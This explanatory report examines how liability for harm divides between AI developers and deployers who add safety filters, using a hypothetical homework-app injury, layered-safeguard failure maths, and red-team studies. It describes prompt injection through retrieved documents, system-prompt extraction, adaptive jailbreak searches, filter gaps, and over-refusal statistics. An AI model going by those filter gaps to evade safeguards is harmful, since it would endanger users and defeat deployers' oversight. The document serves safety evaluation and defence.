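# Dividing responsibility between AI model developers and the deployers who add safety filters

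## Developers, deployers and the layers of checks between a model and its users

Many companies that sell AI products, such as homework apps or chat assistants for banks, did not train the models inside them. The seller, or deployer, often rents a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to produce more of it, from the developer that built it. To prevent harmful answers, the developer trains and tests the model before release, and the deployer adds safety filters, which are components outside the model that block or change harmful requests and replies. Sometimes a harmful answer gets past both companies' checks and somebody is injured, and the companies or a court then have to divide the responsibility.

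In a hypothetical case, a small firm sells a homework helper to families with children aged ten to fourteen. It rents the model from a large AI company, reaches it through a cloud provider's servers, and adds a filter that checks both questions and answers. A twelve-year-old asks for a chemistry experiment that will impress her class. The model replies with steps that release a toxic gas when she tries them in the kitchen, and she ends up in hospital. The AI company's testers had posed as adults asking outright for dangerous recipes, but nobody had tried a child's innocent question. The filter scored the answer for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and let it through because all four scores were low.

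### The parties and the legal terms

The AI company in this story is the developer, which trains the model and tests it before release. The homework firm is the deployer, which builds a product on another company's model. A cloud host sits between them, running the model on its servers and often selling ready-made filters as well. The girl is the user. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) adds the recipient, who is affected by an AI system without having had any part in using it, such as a younger brother in the same kitchen. Sources use these labels differently. EU law uses "deployer" only for the organisation that uses a finished system, and the AI companies' help pages call the firms that build on their models "developers".

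If the girl's parents sue for negligence, they have to show that a company failed to take reasonable care, so the case depends on what the testers tried and how the homework firm chose and set up its filter. Under strict liability, they have to show that the product was defective, no matter how careful its maker was. The product is the homework helper, and the model is a component that one firm supplies and another builds into its product. If the homework firm had altered the model deeply enough, for instance by retraining it on its own lessons, the law might treat the change as a substantial modification and hold the firm liable as a maker of the model too.

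Suppose the court puts the loss at $300,000 and finds both companies liable, but the homework firm has only $50,000. Under joint and several liability, the parents can collect the full $300,000 from the developer. The developer then has recourse, meaning a right to recover the homework firm's share from it, but the firm may be unable to pay that share in full. This moves the risk of an insolvent defendant from the injured family to the other defendant. The companies may also have agreed in advance who would bear the loss through an indemnity, a contractual promise by one to cover the other's losses from certain claims.

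### One request through the layers

Defence in depth is the engineering practice of using several safeguards in series, each called a layer. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), developers are adopting it to limit the damage when an individual safeguard fails, and they apply safeguards during training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards. The layers differ a good deal in what information they receive and who can change them.

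The developer builds the first layer during training by teaching the model to refuse certain requests. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* describes such training for requests that sexualise or endanger minors. The model has more of the text available than any other layer, because it processes the deployer's instructions, the user's message, the earlier conversation and any documents the application has fetched. But it processes them all as one undifferentiated sequence (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026), so an instruction buried in a document can work like one from the deployer. The model also cannot check the age of the person typing. A deployer that rents the model cannot change its refusals or control when the developer updates them.

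The homework firm can supply some of the missing context through the system prompt. The Centre for Future Generations, in *AI governance challenges part 2*, describes this as a set of standing instructions that the application adds to every request without showing them to the user. The firm could use it to tell the model that the user is a child and that experiments need an adult present. OpenAI trains its models to settle conflicts between its own rules, the deployer's and the user's by a "chain of command". But a system prompt inspects nothing and works only as far as the model follows it, so one clever message can defeat both the prompt and the trained refusals. The deployer writes the prompt, sometimes starting from the developer's text. Anthropic mentions a child-safety system prompt that it may provide in its guidelines for organisations serving minors, and warns that such measures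 are "not infallible".

An input filter reads the user's message separately from the model. On Bedrock, the service through which Amazon's cloud arm AWS rents out models, the filter checks the message against each of the deployer's policies in parallel. If it finds a violation, the service discards the model's output and returns a fixed message, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. The girl's question would pass any such filter, and it should, because nothing in the question is harmful. The danger is in the model's answer, which does not exist yet when the filter checks the question. An input filter can also miss material that doesn't come from the user, such as a web page the application fetches for the model to read. Microsoft sells a separate shield against instructions hidden in documents, but it is off by default in the older version of the company's Foundry platform,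 according to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*.

The host usually runs this layer, and the deployer adjusts it within limits. Microsoft lets every customer raise or lower the severity at which its filters block content, but customers need approval to switch the filters off. AWS updates the models behind its filters automatically and recommends that customers keep testing, so a filter that the homework firm tested in spring may have changed by the autumn term.

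Some filters are just lists of forbidden words. Others, called guard models, are trained models that classify prompts or responses, so they can handle wording that nobody thought to list. Their categories still limit them. Under the definitions in Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, violence concerns physical actions intended to hurt or damage, and self-harm concerns actions intended to hurt one's own body. An experiment that injures a child by accident seems to fit neither. Darapaneni and colleagues also note that classifiers trained on English miss Hindi. Deployers can use the host's guard model, write their own, or call the free moderation service described in OpenAI's *Safety best practices*.

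A guard model that reads only prompts or only responses can also miss attacks in which the response looks harmless unless it is read alongside the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found such attacks when they tested an earlier Anthropic system that had one classifier for prompts and another for responses. They replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the response in the context of the prompt, but this took about 50% more compute. To reduce the compute needed, they had a smaller model screen all the traffic and pass roughly a tenth of it to a larger one.

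A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the internal numbers that the model computes for each token, or piece of a word. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, contrast it with a text monitor, a second language model that reads the monitored model's input and output. A probe can raise an alarm in the middle of a sentence, and it needs little extra computation because the monitored model has already done most of the work. Google uses probes in Gemini, its main model. What a probe can detect depends heavily on its training examples. Alfano and colleagues, at the company Reflection AI, built theirs for cyber misuse, and so did Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. There is no reason to expect such a probe to react to a kitchen experiment. Kramár and colleagues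 also found that existing designs trained on short inputs did badly on long ones. Only a party with access to the model's internals can install a probe, so the homework firm, which rents its model, can neither add one nor retrain the developer's.

The output filter reads the answer on its way to the user, and in the girl's case it had a better chance than any other filter, since by then the dangerous steps were there on the page. Like the input filter, it usually comes from the host, and the deployer sets it. The gaps are often mundane:

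- If the application streams its answers, Microsoft's service releases each segment as it is ready and stops when it detects harmful content, so a user may already have read the first half.
- If the filter is down or too slow, the request "still completes without content filtering", in the words of Microsoft, and the deployer's software has to look for an error note in the response to find out.
- AWS, in *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, excludes the model's reasoning, the working text some models write before they answer, from what its filters cover.
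- Where the product is an agent, a system that takes actions through software tools, the filter settings for the agent completely replace those for the underlying model, according to Microsoft. A deployer that set strict rules on the model and looser ones on the agent gets the looser ones.

A filter may also pass every answer in a conversation that goes wrong as a whole. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, point out that existing guardrails largely judge single outputs, while harm in education, mental health and caregiving often builds up over a conversation.

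Monitoring after release can detect patterns of that sort, though usually too late to protect the first person harmed. The developer monitors use across all its customers. In *Safety checks*, OpenAI says it sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk, warns a customer whose traffic repeatedly crosses a high threshold, and cuts off access if the requests continue, usually after seven days. It can also delay an answer while it runs extra checks. OpenAI needs the deployer to send a code for each user so that it can block one person without affecting the app's other users. It recommends these codes but does not require them. OpenAI warns that without them, a whole organisation can temporarily lose access to the company's cyber-capable models.

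The developer's monitoring does not extend into the deployer's product, so it does not show whether a reader was a child or what she did after reading the answer. The deployer can learn such things, for example through a complaints button, if someone reads the complaints. A privacy rule in OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* requires a firm to set up zero data retention before it processes personal data of children under 13. This presumably leaves OpenAI with less to review when something has gone wrong in a children's product.

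All this assumes that the deployer rents access to a model running on the developer's machines. Some developers instead publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone can run the model on their own machines. Much of the control then moves to the deployer.

| Layer | Rented model | Open-weight model that the deployer runs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Developer trains and updates them | Developer trains them; deployer can alter or remove them |
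| System prompt | Deployer writes it | Deployer writes it |
| Input and output filters, including guard models | Host or developer supplies them; deployer adjusts them or adds its own | Deployer chooses and runs them |
| Probes | Developer, or a host with access to the internals | Deployer |
| Monitoring across many products | Developer and host | Nobody, as a rule |

François, Péran and colleagues (2025) report in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that rented models usually come with some filters built in, while deployers of open models have to assemble their own from tools that often do not work together. The tools are improving. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, released free software for running probes inside the programs that serve live traffic. However, responsibility does not automatically follow from control. Developers publish model cards, which describe what a model can do and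 where it fails. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that these cards inform the next firm in the chain but do not assign responsibility to it.

### Why the number of layers says little

A product with three layers does not have three chances of stopping every harm. Darapaneni and colleagues show this with an insurer's document assistant. They chose the detection rates for illustration and measured none of them on a real product. An attacker types a forbidden instruction straight into the chat. The model refuses 60% of such attempts, the input filter stops 70%, and the output filter stops 50%. If the layers fail independently of one another, the share that gets through is the product of the three failure rates:

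0.40 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.06

The attack success rate is the share of deliberate attacks that succeed. The residual rate is the attack success rate with every layer of checks running, here 6%. The attacker then hides the instruction in a document that the assistant will retrieve.

| Layers running | Typed attack gets through | Hidden attack gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 40% | 80% |
| Model and input filter | 12% | 76% |
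| Model, input filter and output filter | 6% | 42% |
| The same, plus a quarantined second model | 6% | 4.2% |

Multiplying the rates for typed attacks gives an expected success rate of 6%, but hidden attacks succeed 42% of the time, seven times as often. The input filter reads the user's message but not the document, so it lowers the success rate of hidden attacks only from 80% to 76%. If it stopped 70% of hidden attacks, as it does typed ones, about 13% would get through. The rest of the gap comes mainly from the model, which resists hidden instructions less well in this example. The remedy in the last row is a second model with no permissions, which reads the untrusted documents and passes on only a structured summary.

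A simulation of 2,000 requests of each type came within 1.5 percentage points of the formula. This confirms the multiplication but doesn't show how real filters behave, since they often fail together, for instance when both come from the same model family. In the same example, the filters also block 4.9% of legitimate requests, an error known as a false refusal.

The homework firm could truthfully tell a court that it had an input filter, but no input filter could have stopped an innocent question. The remaining protections against this injury were the model's own judgement, whatever the system prompt added to it, and an output filter whose categories did not cover accidents.

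### Four combinations of testing and filtering

Here, the developer's testing or the deployer's filtering is "sound" if the company responsible for it did what a careful company in its position would have done, and "faulty" if the company fell short. A sound layer can still miss something, because every filter lets some harmful content through, and a stricter one refuses more legitimate requests, such as homework questions.

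Some invented figures help. Suppose sound testing leaves 10% of a certain kind of dangerous answer in the model, and faulty testing leaves 50%. Suppose a sound filter lets through 10% of those that remain, and a faulty one 50%. With independent failures, the share that reaches a child is:

| | Sound filtering | Faulty filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Sound testing | 1% | 5% |
| Faulty testing | 5% | 25% |

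If both the testing and the filtering were sound, a negligence claim fails, and the girl's family bears the loss unless strict liability applies. If only the testing was faulty, the claim is against the developer. If only the filtering was faulty, perhaps because the homework firm never checked for the error note that reveals an outage, the claim is against the deployer. The parties may still disagree about proof, but in each of these cases at most one company was careless.

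Responsibility is harder to divide when both companies are careless. Correcting either fault would have cut the rate from 25% to 5%, preventing four in five injuries. Courts commonly ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's fault, and here the answer is "probably not" for both defendants. Each fault accounts for 80% of the injuries, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Measuring the extra risk from each fault does not settle the division either. Two careless companies add 24 percentage points compared with two careful ones. Faulty testing alone would have added 4, and faulty filtering alone would also have added 4. The remaining 16 come from the combination, and no fact about either company alone shows how to divide them.

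It may not even be clear how careful each company should have been. The developer can argue that it expected firms serving children to filter for them, and it can point to its own documents. OpenAI, for example, expects such firms to take reasonable steps, which may include age-appropriate filters and monitoring, and Anthropic calls them "best situated" to understand how their users behave. The homework firm can answer that it paid for a model with trained refusals, from a company with far more staff and money to test it. The care expected of each company therefore depends on what the other was supposed to do. Reed and colleagues observe that developers know how their models tend to fail but not how customers will use them, while deployers know the use but are often smaller and less technically capable. Some risks arise only when the two technologies are combined, so neither company could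 have found them by testing its own part.

### Liability, regulatory duty and moral responsibility

People in these disputes use "responsible" to mean several different things and confuse them. Legal liability determines who compensates the girl after an injury. A regulatory duty is owed to a public authority and applies whether or not anyone has been harmed. The homework firm could break US children's privacy law without injuring a child, or comply fully and still put one in hospital. OpenAI tells firms serving minors that they are "solely responsible" for using its services lawfully. This makes the firm, rather than OpenAI, do the work of compliance, but it does not by itself decide whether an injured child, who signed no contract with OpenAI, has a claim against OpenAI.

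Regulators have tended to place duties on the firm that uses a technology, assuming that it knows the risks and can control them. Reed and colleagues, in work that Microsoft helped fund, argue that autonomous AI undermines this assumption because much of the knowledge and control lies further up the supply chain. They would keep the regulated firm primarily responsible but also recognise the responsibility of developers and deployers, according to what each contributed, knew and could have prevented. Their proposal concerns regulation and does not set out how a court should split $300,000, though a judge might find the same criteria useful.

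Moral responsibility concerns what people ought to have done given what they knew, whatever the law says. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) criticizes developers on these grounds, arguing that they select the risk categories, set the thresholds and then judge their own safeguards sufficient, so the party whose conduct is in question decides which risks are tolerable. An incident report should therefore record who made the decisions as well as what the model did. In the invented case, somebody chose to have the testers pose as adults, and somebody at the homework firm accepted four filter categories as enough for ten-year-olds. These people may deserve blame that no court ever assigns, if the family cannot prove what a better test would have found. Strict liability can also make a company pay when nobody there did anything wrong.

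## Experiments on how often attacks get through stacked filters

The 6% residual rate in the insurer's assistant example depended on the layers failing independently. Real layers often miss the same requests, so a filter that does well in its own tests can add little protection to the finished product. To judge whether a better filter would have prevented an injury, a court dividing a loss needs to know how the filter performs on harmful answers the model failed to refuse.

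### Two layers facing the same requests

Suppose a model fails to refuse 10% of a set of harmful requests, and an output filter, tested on the same set, misses 20%. Call these miss rates p1 and p2. The residual rate is the share that both layers miss:

p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1)p2(1−p2))

The first term is the share of harmful requests that get through if the two layers fail independently, here 0.10 × 0.20 = 2%. The second term corrects for overlap, using the correlation ρ (rho) between the layers' failures. ρ is zero when a miss by one layer doesn't change the other's chance of missing, and positive when they tend to miss the same requests. The square root is √(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.20 × 0.80) = 0.12. If ρ is 0.5, the correction is 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06, and 8% of harmful requests get through instead of 2%.

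| Correlation ρ | Residual rate | Share of the model's misses that the filter catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 20% |
| 0.67 | 10% | 0% |

The filter catches 80% of all harmful requests in every row, but the share it catches of those that get past the model ranges from 80% to zero. At a correlation of 0.5, a homework firm that chose the filter for its 80% detection rate would have poor protection, even though the figure is accurate. The correlation cannot rise above two thirds in this example, because at that point the filter already misses everything that the model misses. Below that limit the second layer still helps, as Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, though less than it would if the two layers failed independently.

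The formula is exact only when both layers receive the same input. In a working product, the layers run in sequence, and some, such as a system prompt, change what later layers receive.

### Seven safeguards on two models from 2023

Alotaibi and Ahmed, at King Fahd University of Petroleum and Minerals in Saudi Arabia, measured how far real safeguards overlap. They placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model, and repeated the work on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses much more readily. Both models date from 2023, so the absolute rates are a poor guide to current products. They chose Vicuna as their main target because it is weakly protected, and they needed some failures to measure the correlation between them.

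The seven safeguards were a guard model, two probes at different depths of the network, a filter for improbable wording, a filter for odd strings of text, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a component that sends the model several altered copies of a request and follows the majority of the replies. The researchers used an automated search to seek answers to 100 harmful requests, which they call behaviours. The search adapted its prompts to whichever safeguard it faced. They ran each search three times with different random seeds.

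They distinguish three quantities that earlier work had tended to confuse:

- **The same behaviours are vulnerable.** Each safeguard faces prompts tailored to it, and the comparison shows whether the same harmful requests get past both, perhaps in different wordings.
- **The same prompts get missed.** Both safeguards receive an identical prompt. This is the overlap in the formula above.
- **The assembled stack gives way.** The attack targets all the layers running together. This is the residual rate that a deployer faces.

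None of these can substitute for another. For example, attackers may be able to beat each of two safeguards on the same harmful request, but only with prompts that the other safeguard would have caught.

On vulnerable behaviours, the correlations between pairs of safeguards, excluding the guard model, ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Much of this correlation came from differences in how hard the requests were to get answered, rather than from a weakness the safeguards shared. Even with no safeguard, two runs of the same attack against the model correlated at 0.62. Adjusting for the difficulty of the requests removed 71% of the average correlation between safeguards.

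Many attacks can get past both layers simply because some attacks are harder to stop, even if the layers share no weaknesses. Suppose one attack in ten is especially effective. The model misses 82% of these attacks and 2% of the rest, while the filter misses 92% of them and 12% of the rest. The overall miss rates are again 10% for the model and 20% for the filter. Even if the layers fail independently within each group, 7.8% of all attacks get past both, almost the same as with a correlation of 0.5. A high rate of joint failure is therefore weak evidence that a deployer carelessly chose a filter too similar to the model's own training.

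To measure overlap, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same 800 attack prompts, all from one of the three runs, past every safeguard. On Vicuna, four of the seven safeguards changed the outcome for at most 30 prompts, while the guard model blocked 786. On Llama 2, one probe blocked 514 prompts (64%), but nearly all of them would have failed against the model alone. A deployer could therefore truthfully advertise a 64% block rate for a filter that prevented almost no harm.

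In the main experiment, the guard model alone cut attack success on Vicuna from 74% to 3%. All seven layers together cut it to 2%, but the difference is too small to be meaningful. To learn how the weaker layers combine, Alotaibi and Ahmed removed the guard model and attacked the remaining six together. They compared the result with a prediction based on the separate tests of each layer. The prediction counted a behaviour as vulnerable only if every layer had failed on it.

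| Test | Predicted from separate tests | Measured on the assembled stack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed, Vicuna, six layers | 47% | 57% |
| Attacks that succeed, Llama 2, six layers | 1% | 6% |
| Harmless requests refused, Vicuna, seven layers | 60% | 83% |
| Harmless requests refused, second set, Vicuna, seven layers | 90% | 99.5% |

On Vicuna, the best of the six layers alone let through 65% of attacks, and adding the other five lowered that by about 7 percentage points. Four pairs of safeguards did no better than the stronger safeguard in each pair alone. On Llama 2, the six layers together did no better than the best one alone.

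False refusals were also worse than the separate tests predicted. Out of 100 harmless requests written as counterparts to the harmful ones, the bare Vicuna model refused 8, and adding the guard model raised this to 26. In separate tests, 60 of the requests were refused by at least one safeguard, but the full stack refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused. Two of the layers change how the model generates its reply, and together they caused refusals that neither had caused alone. A deployer that tested its filter without the developer's layers, or a developer that tested its layers without the filter, would have missed these refusals.

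Alotaibi and Ahmed then used a language model to write the attack prompts. This attack had about one thirtieth of the search budget and did worse than the earlier one against every safeguard except the guard model, where it succeeded 19% of the time instead of 3%. It succeeded 22% of the time against the bare model, so the guard model seems to have lowered its success rate by only about 3 percentage points. This comparison is rough because the prompts differed between the two conditions. The guard model had looked like the only safeguard worth adding, but its performance varied the most with the choice of attack.

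The experiment covered single prompts, one set of behaviours and two small models. Newer filters may overlap less. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic found that a probe and a separate classifier picked up partly different signals and did better together than either did alone. They tested this on a fixed collection of known attacks, so it may not hold against attacks that adapt to the filters. The probe in the Vicuna experiment blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests but blocked none once the search adapted to it.

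### An output filter for fixed text

A filter can do much better when it has to stop a known piece of text. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three invented secrets, such as an access code, into a system prompt and had an automated attacker try to extract them. This is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker uses crafted text to make a model follow their instructions instead of its operator's. The model was Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters switched off, so the test mostly concerned layers a deployer would add. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing.

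The study compared nine configurations. Five used a single safeguard of a common type, such as security rules in the system prompt or a screen on the user's input. After 250 attacks, each of the five had leaked only part of its instructions. In longer runs all five leaked nearly everything, the weakest after 390 attacks and the strongest after 2,770. One leaked in 0.4% of attempts in the short test and 3.8% in the long one, and its worst leak grew from a fragment of the instructions to nearly all of them. A deployer that stopped testing after 250 attacks would have recorded accurate results but greatly underestimated how much these configurations could leak.

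Deep and colleagues tested an output filter that blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt. In three runs of 5,000 attacks, none produced a leak, whether the filter worked alone or with all the other layers. When they removed the filter from the full stack, 23 of 5,000 attacks produced a leak.

The 23 leaks were minor. Each secret that appeared word for word added 0.30 to an attack's score, and the highest score was 0.10, so none of the leaks revealed a secret verbatim. Used together, five safeguards that had each failed alone protected the secrets. This is better evidence for stacking than anything in the Vicuna experiment, although the attacker might have got further in a longer run.

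The output filter's perfect record needs more caution, because the filter and the program that counted leaks both searched for exact pieces of the system prompt. A paraphrased or encoded secret would have passed the filter and gone uncounted, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. The method also requires knowing the forbidden text in advance, so it could protect a bank's access codes, but the homework firm cannot list every way of describing an experiment that releases toxic gas.

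### Figures for recent models

The rates that developers publish for 2026 models are much lower than those for Vicuna, and they have been falling. The *International AI Safety Report* noted a decline in successful prompt injections during 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, such attacks failed in all 129 of the company's browser tests. On a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, they succeeded in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Zero successes in 129 tests is a strong result, but a true success rate of about 2% could still produce it if the tests are independent.

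Many of these figures describe only one layer or one attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer what it would normally refuse. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so the model layer has improved a lot. But OpenAI also runs classifiers around the model, so the remaining 8.5% is a miss rate for the first layer (p1 in the formula), not a residual rate. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier in Claude Fable 5 blocks a particular jailbreak technique, which had become famous because it prompted US export controls, in over 99% of cases. This figure doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks other techniques.

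Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, is an exception because Anthropic published its results by setting, number of attempts, and whether safeguards were added. In a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat, a prompt injection attack failed on all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the figure had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, a reduction of roughly a quarter.

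Repeated attempts were also far from independent. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would reach 79%. It took 200, presumably because attacks succeeded quickly in some test cases and hardly ever in others. Which figure is relevant to a deployer depends on whether its product lets the same person try 200 times. The deployer can limit repeated attempts, but the developer often cannot.

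### What stricter filters cost

A lower attack success rate may mean that the system refuses more of everything. Anthropic says its classifiers block a "safety margin" of harmless or low-risk requests around the content they aim to stop, for greater assurance. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic then cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false refusals, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. A firm selling a biology tutor built on Fable 5 would presumably have noticed fewer refusals without changing its own product.

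Training can reduce both unsafe responses and false refusals, but it doesn't always. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests better than its predecessor and also refused fewer harmless ones. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also made more false refusals.

Rates of false refusal also depend heavily on which harmless requests a tester chooses. Cunningham and colleagues report that their newest classifier system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier one. The Vicuna stack refused 83% of harmless requests. Some of that gap comes from better filters and some from different test material. Most real traffic has nothing to do with dangerous subjects, whereas Alotaibi and Ahmed used requests that resemble harmful ones. If one request in a thousand is borderline, a filter that wrongly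 blocks half of all borderline requests will block only 0.05% of traffic. Borderline questions are much more common in chemistry homework, so the homework firm should expect more false refusals than the developer's overall figure suggests, and it may be tempted to loosen its own filter.

### How the counting rule, test set and grader change a rate

In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) examined every decision made by CASCADE, a system they had built. CASCADE screens text that passes through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. It can allow a text, block it or refer it to a person. The researchers tested it on 3,479 malicious and 1,521 harmless texts. Calculating an error rate requires deciding whether a referral counts as a block.

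| Same run of CASCADE, without its optional review model | Referrals count as blocks | Only outright blocks count |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious texts stopped | 94.8% | 0.8% |
| Harmless texts stopped | 11.7% | 1.5% |

A brochure that quoted only the 94.8% and the 1.5% would be accurate but misleading, because neither column shows that the system sent 68.5% of all traffic to a human reviewer, which few businesses could afford. Adding a language model to review some of the doubtful cases turned 1,492 referrals into blocks but did not change the left-hand column.

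The test set also inflated CASCADE's results. Two thirds of the texts consisted of another text inside one of five standard wrappers, and the wrappers differed between malicious and harmless texts. A simple rule based only on the wrapper caught 73% of the malicious texts with no false alarms, while a purpose-built engine with 93 patterns caught 61%. On distinct texts without wrappers, CASCADE stopped 86% of the malicious ones and 21% of the harmless ones, counting referrals as stops.

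The most important finding for a lawsuit is that the system did not work as its own documentation described. The rule meant to block high-scoring texts did so only among the first 48 requests. Without the review model, every later block came from a component meant for checking outputs, which was running on the opening characters of the input and reacting to words like "password". It blocked, for example, a harmless question about resetting a forgotten password. The released code contained four different values for one of the thresholds, and the settings files selected one that the records contradict. If careful researchers can be this wrong about their own filter, a deployer's configuration file is poor proof of what its filter was doing when an accident happened. Records of individual decisions are much better evidence, if the deployer kept them.

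These experiments also need a person, or more often a program, to judge whether each answer was harmful. Alotaibi and Ahmed used a language model as the grader, and its verdict changed on 4.7% of repeated, identical requests. It also declined to grade 240 of about 8,000 responses, most of which a second grader judged harmful. Counting those 240 as failed attacks would have lowered the success rates by 7 to 9 points for most safeguards. One of the researchers then graded 618 responses by hand, mostly difficult ones, and found 494 harmful, while the automated graders had found 402. Errors of this size are far too small to explain the gap between 3% and 74% for the guard model, but they might explain a difference of a few points between two competing filters.

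Some studies deliberately define success narrowly. Cunningham and colleagues were concerned with weapons capable of mass casualties, so they counted a high-risk vulnerability only if one attack obtained answers to more than five of eight target questions, each at least half as good as an unprotected model's. An attack that obtained one complete and dangerous answer would not have counted. Their earlier system had 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, and its replacement had 2 in 226,000. These rates can't be compared with the percentages in other studies, because most of their queries were steps in the search for an attack. In over 1,700 hours of testing the final design, nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions, though experts outside the paid testing programme had found some for an intermediate version.

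Developers and outside testers sometimes disagree about a single case. SecurityWeek reports that a researcher shared what appeared to be harmful output from Fable 5, and Anthropic replied that some of it had not come from the model and the rest was general information already available in public sources. Checking whether information is already public is sensible if the worry is that AI will help somebody build a weapon, but it would not help the girl in the kitchen. Instructions for releasing a toxic gas may well be in a library book, so a grader looking for hard-to-find information would record her conversation as safe.

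### What each company can measure

The developer can test its model against many kinds of attack, with and without its own classifiers, and it has more computing power and more expert testers than most of its customers. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model, sold with different safeguards. But the developer does not have the deployer's system prompt, filter settings or users. The homework firm can measure how its filter handles children's questions and how often it blocks legitimate homework, but it cannot look inside the model.

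Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that this division leaves a gap between the two usual kinds of test. Model tests examine the model apart from the products that use it. Tests of a finished application may detect a bad result, but they treat the model as a black box and often can't show which component caused the problem.

The homework firm could attack its own finished product and count the successes, but it faces several obstacles when it rents the model. Thousands of deliberately harmful requests look like abuse in the developer's monitoring, and the developer could cut off the firm's access. To find out what the filter contributes, the firm would also need the model's answers with the filters off, and the host may require approval for that. A small firm's testers may give up long before a persistent attacker would, as the long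 runs by Deep and colleagues suggest. Any update to the model or a filter can also make the result outdated.

The developer and deployer could together run the same prompts through the bare model, each layer separately and the complete product, and record every layer's decision on each prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend testing both the undefended model and the assembled stack, and they could do this without a developer's help because their models had open weights. A deployer with the skill and money could do the same if it runs an open-weight model.

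Without a shared test, the developer and the deployer have only their separate figures. If they correctly report that the model misses 10% of harmful requests and the filter misses 20% of the same kind, the share that gets past both could be anything from zero to 10%.

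## Economic models of two firms that can each reduce the same risk

Even if the developer and the deployer knew exactly how often their layers failed together, each would still have to decide how much to spend on its own layer. That decision depends on how much the other firm spends and on who pays for the harm that neither layer prevents.

Suppose each deployer receives 1,000 harmful requests a year, and each one that gets through causes $10,000 of harm. The developer's model misses 10% of harmful requests. The developer could cut this to 5% for $300,000 a year.

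| | Yearly harm if the model misses 10% | Yearly harm if it misses 5% | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One deployer without a filter | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| One deployer with an independent filter that misses 20% | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Fifty deployers with such filters | $10,000,000 | $5,000,000 | $5,000,000 |

The improvement costs $300,000, three times what it saves at one deployer with a filter. But the developer pays for it once and every customer benefits, so it breaks even at three such deployers and saves $5 million across fifty. A court that weighed the cost only against the harm at one homework firm would excuse the developer too easily.

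The calculation also assumes that the filter works as well on the model's failures as on everything else. If the filter misses at least 60% of the failures that the improvement would remove, the improvement pays for itself with a single deployer.

### How liability rules affect each firm's care

In 1987, Steven Shavell published a book on the economics of accident law, as did William Landes and Richard Posner. They ask which rules lead people to take precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent. Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* separates accidents that only one party can prevent from those that two parties can. In the textbook two-party case, one party is the victim, such as a pedestrian who could look before crossing. Here both parties are companies, and the injured child could have done little to prevent the harm.

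To compare the rules, suppose a filter costs each of the fifty deployers $250,000 a year. Suppose also that the firms consider only their own costs, can afford any damages, and don't pay one another for safety. The best outcome is for the developer to improve its model and for every deployer to filter, which brings total spending and harm to $17.8 million.

| Liability rule | Developer improves the model? | Deployers filter? | Spending plus harm |
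|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | No | No | $50.0 million |
| Strict liability, deployers pay everything | No | Yes | $22.5 million |
| Strict liability, developer pays everything | Yes | No | $25.3 million |
| Strict liability, half each | No | Yes | $22.5 million |
| Negligence, with the right standard for each firm | Yes | Yes | $17.8 million |

Putting all the liability on one firm leaves the other with no reason to spend on reducing the risk. In this example, splitting it equally doesn't solve the problem, because the deployer stops buying a filter if the developer improves the model. With the existing model, a deployer without a filter pays $500,000, half of the $1,000,000 in harm. With a filter, it pays $250,000 for the filter and $100,000 for its half of the remaining harm, so it buys one. With the improved model, the deployer pays $250,000 without a filter and $300,000 with one.

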